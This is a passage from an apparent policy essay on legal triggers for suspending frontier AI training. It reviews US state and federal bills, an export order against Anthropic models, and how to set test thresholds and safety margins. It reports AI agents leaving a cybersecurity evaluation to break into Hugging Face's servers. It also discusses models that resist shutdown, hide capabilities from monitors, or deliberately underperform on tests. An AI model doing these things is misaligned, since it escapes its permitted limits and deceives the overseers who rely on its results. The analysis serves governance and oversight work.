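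New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its starting date and describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that takes effect at about the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026), large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement the other two laws lack. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own stopping rule, but training runs are much shorter than a year, so the run may already have finished.

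The sponsors of the three laws seem to accept that disclosure does not slow companies down, since they have also sought a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, they asked the leading companies to agree among themselves to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with independent checks (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

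### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government restricted two frontier models in June 2026 without using any of these laws. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving an order to suspend access by anyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) sets out what was known at that point, nearly all of it from Anthropic, because the government did not publish or explain the order. Anthropic called the order an export controls directive that cited "national security authorities". By Anthropic's account, the government was concerned about reported methods of jailbreaking the models, meaning ways to get past the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

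The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled access to the models, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Because news reports attributed the order to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Just Security concluded that its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters, usually about particular customers, to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No earlier order had covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and this one applied to models that had not faced export restrictions before.

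The legal argument was more about how far this power extends than whether it exists. A flaw in a chatbot's safeguards is very different from a shipment to a weapons programme, although the difference might be smaller for a model that helps with biological weapons. Some observers also suspected that officials were singling out Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The administration had previously made a point of leaving AI companies alone. In May 2025 it had announced the end of the previous government's export rule for AI, and an executive order earlier in June 2026 had praised the results of cutting regulation.

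It is unclear when or on what terms the restriction ended. In late July, the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) still cited it. Lieu said the department had restricted access because the two models' hacking abilities were so advanced, whereas Anthropic attributed the restriction to a fault in the safeguards. These explanations call for different remedies, and without a published order an outsider can't tell which remedy would have satisfied the government. Politico reported the same week that the White House had also clamped down on OpenAI models, and that foreign governments were growing wary of Washington's control over systems they used. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch".

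The order stopped access to the models, but no one has reported that it stopped any training. By September Anthropic had trained and assessed the successor, Mythos 5.1. Read literally, a ban on access by any foreign national might have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers away from the models, which could have slowed work on them as a side effect. The episode is therefore a limited precedent for a training suspension, but it does show that a government can cut off a leading model at short notice using a law written for other purposes. Just Security's main complaint was that, without broader safety rules, the department might have no alternative to private, one-off directives. With a fixed trigger, Anthropic would at least have known which result had caused the order and which change would lift it.

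### What Congress has proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give such orders a proper legal basis, though it is narrower than press coverage suggested. The Department of Homeland Security could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing, not merely because it thought a model too dangerous. One such incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system; or a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that nobody intended.

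A test score therefore could not trigger the power. In the earlier example of Tern, even if the model had broken into all 20 test systems, the department would have had no grounds for an order until something went wrong outside the test. The exclusion is understandable, because companies would test less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown. But it also prevents the department from using the bill's main power when a suspension would do the most good.

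The July break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify under this definition. OpenAI's agents started from a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. That reading is probably wrong, because the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of testing it covers, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents left theirs when they reached another company's servers. The drafters may not have considered this problem, since one version of the text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

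Once an incident had occurred, the department could order any action proportionate to it. The bill lists stopping the model from running, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts, and shutting the system down. It doesn't list halting training, but the list is not exhaustive, and another part of the bill mentions throttling the computing power allocated to a system, so a lawyer could argue that an order might extend to a training run. The bill covers companies that make such technology available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, but it doesn't specify whether a company that qualifies through one product must also answer for a model it has never released. If lawmakers want the power to cover training and internal use, they should write that into the bill.

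Lieu's bill was introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

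Two U.S. Senate proposals focus on release. The older, S. 2938, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over information about a model's training and design. No one could deploy a system without complying. The ban would be automatic in the sense that it needs no order from an official. But it depends on whether the developer has cooperated, so a model could do very badly in the evaluation without triggering the ban.

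The newer bill is a draft that three senators were negotiating in September 2026: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain advanced models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should test the models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could appeal to AI companies but worry California.

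A power to block release is worth having, but it does nothing about dangers that arise during a company's own testing, as happened at Hugging Face. A developer whose release is blocked could also keep the model for its own researchers, who would then use it to build the next one.

Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the federal bill that would most clearly stop training. Sanders unveiled it on 23 September, and it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to MeriTalk, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress established federal safety rules. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous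 capabilities throughout their life. It would also supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

The bill contains both a pause and a permanent prohibition. The pause would begin when the bill became law, without any test of capability, and end when Congress passed safety rules. Given Congress's record on AI, that could take years, which supporters may see as an advantage and opponents will call effectively a ban. The permanent prohibition does depend on a level of ability, since it covers systems that surpass human intelligence. Testers would need a much more exact definition to apply it to a checkpoint, because models already surpass nearly all people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The monitoring and removal powers come nearest to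 a capability threshold that officials could use, because developers already test for both of the abilities in the summary.

None of these federal bills has much time left. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the new Congress, but it must go through the whole process again.

### California's December bills

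California legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's standard for reporting to the government. AB 1 would widen that standard and speed up reporting. It would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company, to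 every developer spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill texts, notes that AB 1 would lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. The California Office of Emergency Services could stop work by issuing emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident, and could also order a company to disclose information about one. These orders would be discretionary, broadly like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, so a bad result in the assessment before internal use would not trigger one automatically. Still, the assessment and the embedded evaluators would supply much of what a mandatory suspension needs, because the state would learn of a dangerous result early and from someone other than the developer. A legislature could later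 add a sentence requiring work to stop after a particular result.

SB 11 is blunter. Mowshowitz calls it an outright moratorium but does not analyse it. It appears to be State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, as described in The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Another McNerney measure would require continuous human oversight by outside evaluators. Like the Sanders pause, a moratorium of this kind would start when the law takes effect, not when a test result triggers it. It would halt most frontier development if the bill defines self-improvement broadly, but might halt very little if the definition is narrow. Separating self-improvement from ordinary work is hard because AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies.

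### How SB 27 would work

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow AI development without stopping it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how it would do this in *Analyzing SB 27*. They favour the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they also criticize it at length. The bill would apply to "very large frontier developers", meaning those that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs.

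From 1 April 2027 each of these developers would face an R&D compute cap, a limit on the share of its computing power that it may spend on frontier research and development. Training, experiments and running AI agents that do research would all count towards that share. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. If the legislature chose 60%, a company using 70 of its 100 units of computing power for research could comply by moving 10 units to serving customers or to safety work. It could also leave its research unchanged and add 17 units for customers, because 70 is just under 60% of 117. Because the cap limits a proportion, a company with a fast-growing business could keep expanding its research, while one with few customers would have to cut back. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, who likes other parts of the bill, is worried about fractional caps like this one.

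The cap could delay a large training run that would take the company over its share of computing power, whether or not the model was dangerous. It would not delay training a dangerous model if the company stayed within its share.

The second mechanism is a compulsory waiting period. It could be longer than the 14 days that Anthropic has promised to observe, but the bill leaves this number blank too. The period would start when the developer last changed the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Until it ended, the company could train the model further, test it, sell it to customers and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. If the period were 60 days, a model finished on 1 May could go on sale that day, but the company's researchers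 could not use it to develop the next model until 30 June.

This restricts internal use but expressly permits training. On a literal reading, each further round of training would restart the waiting period, so a developer that wanted its researchers to have the model soon would have to leave it unchanged for a while. That might be a useful side effect, since testers would have a fixed version to examine. The restriction also leaves an odd gap, because customers could use the model for AI research from the first day. Lifland and colleagues worry that startups would use it for research that then reached the developer.

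They consider a different gap more serious. The waiting period covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They think methods improve so fast that a new model just below the threshold can probably outperform the older, larger models that a delay of several months would leave available. They recommend removing or revising the exemption, and they have a similar concern about the compute cap. The criticism is persuasive because the number of operations is only a loose measure of a model's ability.

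SB 27's third part comes closest to a mandatory suspension. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress. According to The San Francisco Focal, it could intervene when AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. It could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, delay the internal use of new models, or require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risk. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options first. Mowshowitz reads the bill as potentially allowing limits on how fast AI capabilities advance, and even on how far.

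An absolute limit could become a capability threshold. For example, the office might require work on a model to stop once the model achieves a set result on a specified test, and to resume only with the office's permission. Such a rule would meet the definition of a mandatory suspension. The published accounts describe no requirement that the office make one, and its duty to consider milder options first would push it towards a weaker rule. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year ago, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. That fear is reasonable, since so much would depend on a state office whose findings would have to rest on the same uncertain tests that made Anthropic's policy unworkable.

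Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of SB 27, and Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees among those who have welcomed it. But the timetable is very tight. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* says the session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, less than three months before the cap is due to apply. An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes. To meet the April date, the legislature would normally have to pass SB 27 as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the new governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign it. A federal law like the September draft could then override it.

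## Setting the trigger

To impose an automatic stop under SB 27, California's emergency office would have to choose a test and a score, as would anyone drafting a new statute. Each choice limits the next, so drafters make them in order. They name a harm, identify the ability that would make it possible, and find tests for that ability. They then set the trigger and the safety margin, decide how often developers must test, and say who may change these choices later.

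### From a harm to a test

A suspension rule has to name a concrete harm, such as a cyberattack that leaves a city without power for a week, because testers can't measure "dangerous AI". Drafters can then ask what would-be attackers lack today. Attackers probably lack experts who can break into a well-defended network, and a model that could do it alone would end that shortage. The capability threshold should define this ability exactly, stating how strong the defences are, how much human help the model gets, how many attempts it may make and how much it may spend.

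The ability that triggers a suspension can be too general or too specific. A threshold of expert programming would halt training of many models that pose little danger. A threshold of successfully attacking a working power grid couldn't be tested safely, so the first proof of that ability might be a real disaster. A useful threshold lies between these, at a step that an attacker can't skip and that testers can imitate safely.

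Recursive self-improvement is harder to define. METR, the independent evaluator, added tasks that need judgement to its measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the same article mentions an earlier METR study which found that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, so a threshold that required good judgement could miss a large acceleration.

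Measuring the pace of research directly might work better, but that evidence is also hard to interpret. METR's evaluators had unusually good access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What the Zero Energy tests measured

A suitable test already exists for the power-cut example. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The institute modelled it on a company network, planned its defences around realistic threats and put the design through a security review. Nobody planted a way in, so a model had to find one and exploit it without help. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards,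 and a rule about ability should require the same.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had designated as Critical in September, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute's own blog post of 1 December gives a median cost of $168. Real attacks would usually be harder, because the test network had no security team watching it and a setup error gave the model a head start.

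Zero Energy is a good test for defining a capability threshold but a poor one for setting a trigger, because models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in one generation. If a rule had set the threshold at 10 successful runs out of 12 and the trigger at 6, Sol's results would have given no warning, and GPT-6 Astra would have passed both numbers at once. Tests on checkpoints between the two models might have detected the increase. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

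Tests that credit partial progress provide earlier warning. An older and easier range, The Last Ones, divides an attack on a company network into 32 steps. The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A regulator counting only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, even though it was already completing half the steps on average.

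*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, gives a different picture of the model. It includes results from FrontierCyber, a set of tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

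A rule that required one Elite success would have let GPT-6 Astra's training continue, while a rule based on Zero Energy would have stopped it. Both tests are reasonable, since they correspond roughly to the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level, which are finding flaws in many hardened systems and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The difficulty labels may also be unreliable, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Rule-makers would do better to base the trigger on how models perform than on how difficult people expect a task to be. They could use a demanding test like Zero Energy to define the threshold and graded tests of the same ability to set the trigger.

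### Computing power as the alternative

A trigger based on computing power avoids most of these problems. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before the run starts, and bad testing can't lower the count, so a limit on operations needs almost no allowance for measurement error.

But the count tracks ability only loosely, partly because training can become more efficient and partly because a model may get further on a task if it can work for longer. For this second reason, the AI Security Institute plots progress on The Last Ones against the number of tokens a model uses during the attack, up to 100 million. The model uses those tokens after training, so a limit on training operations doesn't count them.

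An uncertain test of ability is therefore a better basis for suspending training than a precise count of operations, provided that the rule allows for the uncertainty. The count can still determine when to test. If a developer must test a checkpoint each time the run uses a fixed amount of computing power, it can't delay an awkward result by choosing its own test dates.

### What METR can and can't measure

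METR's main measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than people do. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

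In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, which makes measurement harder because there are fewer people left to compare them against.

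METR has struggled to keep its tests ahead of the models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The improved set had stayed reliable at the top of its range for just over three months, less than one doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete.

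Estimates become very uncertain near the top of a test's range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more there. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A correction of that size could move a model that had just crossed a legal trigger back below it.

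A trigger depends on the level of METR's time horizons, which is less well established than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied how METR treats the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

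### How far below the threshold

A safety margin has to cover the growth in a model's ability before anyone can act on the next result. Suppose a checkpoint scores just below the trigger, so training continues. The developer tests again after six weeks, and running the test and checking the result take two more. That is realistic, because METR's own evaluations take at least one to two weeks. Eight weeks have passed between one test and the decision on the next, and at METR's pace ability would have grown by

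2^(8 weeks ÷ 3.6 months) ≈ 1.4 times.

If the model must still be below the capability threshold when the decision comes, it must have started below about 70% of the threshold (1 ÷ 1.4), so the trigger should be near that level.

That assumes an accurate test. If a test might show only half of the model's real ability, the trigger has to be halved, to about 35%. A twofold allowance is reasonable, given the factor of 2.3 in the reanalysis and that testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. In general, the trigger should be the threshold divided by the expected growth and then by the largest underestimate the rule-maker wants to guard against.

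| Time from one test to the decision on the next | Growth in ability | Trigger if the test is accurate | Trigger if the test may show half the true ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.09 times | 92% | 46% |
| 4 weeks | 1.19 times | 84% | 42% |
| 8 weeks | 1.43 times | 70% | 35% |
| 13 weeks | 1.78 times | 56% | 28% |
| 26 weeks | 3.16 times | 32% | 16% |

Anthropic's six-month testing interval would put the trigger below a third of the threshold even with a perfect test. If tests are eight weeks apart, better measurement raises the trigger more than more frequent testing does. Testing every two weeks instead would raise it from 35% to 46%, while eliminating the twofold uncertainty in measurement would raise it to 70%. A developer could also pause the run during the two weeks of checking, which would leave six weeks of growth and allow a trigger at 77%, but its computers would sit idle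 after every test.

A low trigger can stop training well below the threshold. If the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours, a trigger at 70% of it would be 28 hours, just above the best public models in METR's November report. A trigger at 35% would be 14 hours, which those models have already passed. Opponents would fairly call this a moratorium in disguise. Supporters could reply that the trigger is low because we don't know how capable the models are, and that developers can raise it by paying for better tests.

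A serious weakness of the growth figure is that METR's trend runs across finished models, many from different companies, and may not hold within one training run. Ability could jump when a new stage of RL begins, or hardly change for weeks. Growth is uneven even between finished models. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, while the November trend would predict 1.6, but the confidence interval is wide, so much of the difference could be noise.

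Comparing checkpoints of a single model provides a little evidence. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still do better by at least that much nearly one time in five by chance. But the newer checkpoint also solved a range based on an industrial control system that no previous model had passed, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. A regulator could ask developers for their scores at each checkpoint of past runs and base the margin on the steepest eight-week rise. Until it has those figures, METR's trend is a reasonable starting point, but probably not a cautious one.

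Setting the trigger as a percentage of the threshold also makes sense only on a scale where doubling has a consistent meaning. In the earlier example of Tern, the threshold was 10 of 20 test systems and the trigger was 6, but a model that breaks into 14 systems can't double its score. Even time horizons are an uneven scale in places. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters less for a threshold measured in days, because difficulty rose almost regularly with task length outside that range. For a simple count of successes, rule-makers should base the margin on how quickly past models' scores rose.

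### False alarms and missed crossings

A test that is usually right can still stop many harmless models. If 100 of 1,000 checkpoints have crossed the threshold, a test with 90% sensitivity will flag 90 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it will also wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. A third of the 135 resulting suspensions would therefore stop a model that had not crossed. Of the 865 checkpoints that pass, 10 have crossed, or about 1.2%.

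The reliability of a positive result depends heavily on the prior. Early in a run, when perhaps 1% of checkpoints would have crossed the threshold, the same positive result would be right only about 15% of the time. A second, independent test helps. If a model with a 10% prior tests positive once, the chance that it has crossed is 67%. A second positive raises that to 97%, and a negative lowers it to 17%, which is still above the prior. A negative retest therefore doesn't cancel the first result, though developers will tend to treat it as if it does.

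More tests also produce more false alarms. If a developer must run ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that a harmless model sets off at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Requiring two positive results before a stop would cut that chance to about 9%. This is sensible if all ten tests measure the same ability, but if one covers biological weapons and another hacking, a real danger in one field might never produce a second positive. In that case, it would be better to stop after the first positive and quickly repeat that test with new tasks. Real tests are seldom fully independent, because testers reuse tools and task designs, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be below 40%. But a retest that shares a fault with the original could repeat the mistake.

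How certain should a regulator be before it requires a stop? Let p be the probability that the model has crossed, C_false the cost of stopping one that has not, and C_miss the cost of letting one that has crossed continue. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and continuing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Stopping is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

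p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a crossing is as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the rule should require a stop when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the figure is 10%, and the model with one positive and one negative result stays stopped. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the figure is 1%, and even a model that passed its only test should stop, because its chance of having crossed is 1.2%. Someone who holds that last view needs a better test before any training near the threshold can continue.

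Nobody knows C_false or C_miss well. C_false includes idle computers, delays to useful products and any ground lost to rivals. C_miss is the extra risk from continuing to train until the next chance to stop, not the full harm of a catastrophe, since most models that cross a threshold won't cause one. The formula still helps because people have to state their assumptions to use it. It also gives a good reason to invest in quick retests. A false alarm that delays training by eight days does much less harm than one that delays it by six months, and if C_false falls, the rule can require a stop on weaker evidence.

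Rule-makers should do this calculation in advance, repeat it with several plausible priors and costs, and write only the resulting score into the rule. If an official had to estimate p for each model, the suspension would become a discretionary order, and the developer would dispute the prior every time.

### "Shown to have crossed" or "cannot rule out"

The wording of a rule involves the same trade-off. A law could require a stop only when tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, or whenever tests cannot rule it out. OpenAI applied the second standard to Astra in August. If "show" means a probability above 95%, then by the formula the first standard makes sense only if a needless stop is 19 times as harmful as a missed crossing. Setting the second standard at 5% implies that a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful as a needless stop.

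The choice of standard can matter more than the threshold itself. The interval for Opus 4.6's estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold were a hypothetical 40 hours, a regulator who had to rule out a crossing would require a stop, because the upper end is above 40. Under the other standard, training could continue until the lower end had also passed 40. The upper end is about 12 times the lower one. If that ratio held, a developer could train for about 13 months longer under the second standard, at METR's pace.

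There are reasonable arguments for requiring proof. Governments normally have to justify an order that costs a company a great deal of money, and test scores can overstate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at 80% success. Its METR-style horizons, estimated from an index of general capability, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These findings should make rule-makers cautious about using software benchmarks to predict the automation of research. They matter less for hacking tests, where a simulated network resembles the real target fairly closely. If a test is known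 to overstate ability, rule-makers can raise the threshold to correct for it without also demanding near-certainty.

The main argument for a "cannot rule out" trigger is that it gives developers a reason to pay for precise tests, because vague results would stop their training. If the law instead required proof that a model had crossed the threshold, vague results would let training continue. The "cannot rule out" standard may be unfair when the science isn't ready to give precise results, but the company is the one that wants to proceed, and it has the model, staff and money to find out more.

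The phrase needs a number, because no finite set of tests can rule anything out. A model that fails 12 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 consecutive failures. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs, 59 attempts would cost about $10,000 in computing. Failed runs may last longer and cost more, and someone has to build the range, but a frontier developer can easily afford this. A workable rule would require training to stop unless the upper limit on the model's success rate, at a stated confidence level, is below the trigger. Rule-makers should set the trigger to allow for growth in capability and faults in the test, and the confidence level to allow for chance, so that they don't count the same uncertainty twice.

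### How a good test goes bad

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, a task they call elicitation. METR tries different tools and instructions on a small set of tasks, then runs the main set with six attempts at each task. Afterwards its staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. A company with a deadline could skip most of this and still report its score truthfully. The rule should therefore prescribe testing a version without safeguards, with a minimum number of attempts, a generous token budget and enough practice time. Models may also deliberately underperform, which is another reason to trust a low score less than a high one. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and it writes in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that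 the measurements were not misleading. A regulator could require similar answers and penalize false ones.

Tests also become too easy. Once models succeed nearly every time, their scores don't show whether they have just crossed the threshold or are far beyond it. The law has to provide for this in advance. Letting training continue whenever no usable test existed would give developers little reason to help build new ones, but requiring it to stop could shut down the industry if tests ran short. A fair compromise would be for the regulator to keep a harder test in reserve and start using it when any model passes half of the current one. If the regulator had no test in reserve, developers could continue training for a short fixed period with more frequent checks.

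Training to the test usually inflates scores, since developers like to advertise good results, but under a suspension rule they would want their models to fail. A company could train a model to do badly on the kinds of task it expects to see, while leaving the underlying ability in place for anyone who asks in another way. Old test questions can also leak into the training data by accident and cause false alarms, as in Tern's case. Keeping test tasks secret helps with both problems. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, for open models, uses only computing providers that retain no data. Outsiders should write the tasks for a legal test and replace some of them each time.

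The most awkward incentive is to avoid testing. A developer that doesn't test a checkpoint can't learn that it must stop, and if the rule penalizes every bad result, extra tests only add to the developer's risk. Given the 40% figure, even a developer with a harmless model has reason to run fewer tests. The rule should make the scheduled tests compulsory and treat a missed one as a positive result. A bad score on a voluntary extra test could lead to a prompt official retest rather than an immediate suspension. The public would face some risk until the retest, but without this allowance developers probably wouldn't run extra tests at all.

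### The schedule and who may change it

Developers should test after a fixed number of weeks or a fixed increase in training operations, whichever comes first, because a run can use far more computing power in some weeks than in others. They should also test when they begin a new stage of post-training and before staff start using the model widely. Because the margin depends on the interval between tests, a developer that wants to test less often should have to accept a lower trigger. The regulations could include the table above almost unchanged, with METR's doubling time as a figure that the regulator updates.

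That figure needs regular updating. Cotra writes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. A regulator using that pace would have set the eight-week trigger a little above 80%, which would have been too high at the pace METR found in November.

Legislators should choose the harms and the abilities, because those choices depend on how much risk the public should accept. They can't revise a statute every three months, so a regulator should choose the tests and set the trigger, with advice from evaluators who don't depend on developers for income. Developers could propose changes and comment on drafts, but they shouldn't approve them. When OpenAI and Anthropic started revising their own rules just as those rules began to apply, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the reason was better evidence or convenience.

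The regulator should publish its reasons for each change to a trigger, and it should be able to lower a trigger immediately if a test turns out to miss something. Raising a trigger should take longer and apply only to future tests. Otherwise, the developer of a suspended model could end the suspension by persuading the regulator to raise the trigger, even if no one had learned more about the model.

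## Stopping the work and allowing it to restart

When a test result meets the trigger, engineers need instructions they can follow the same day. These instructions should cover which work stops, what happens to the existing model, and what the company must do before work can resume.

### The first days

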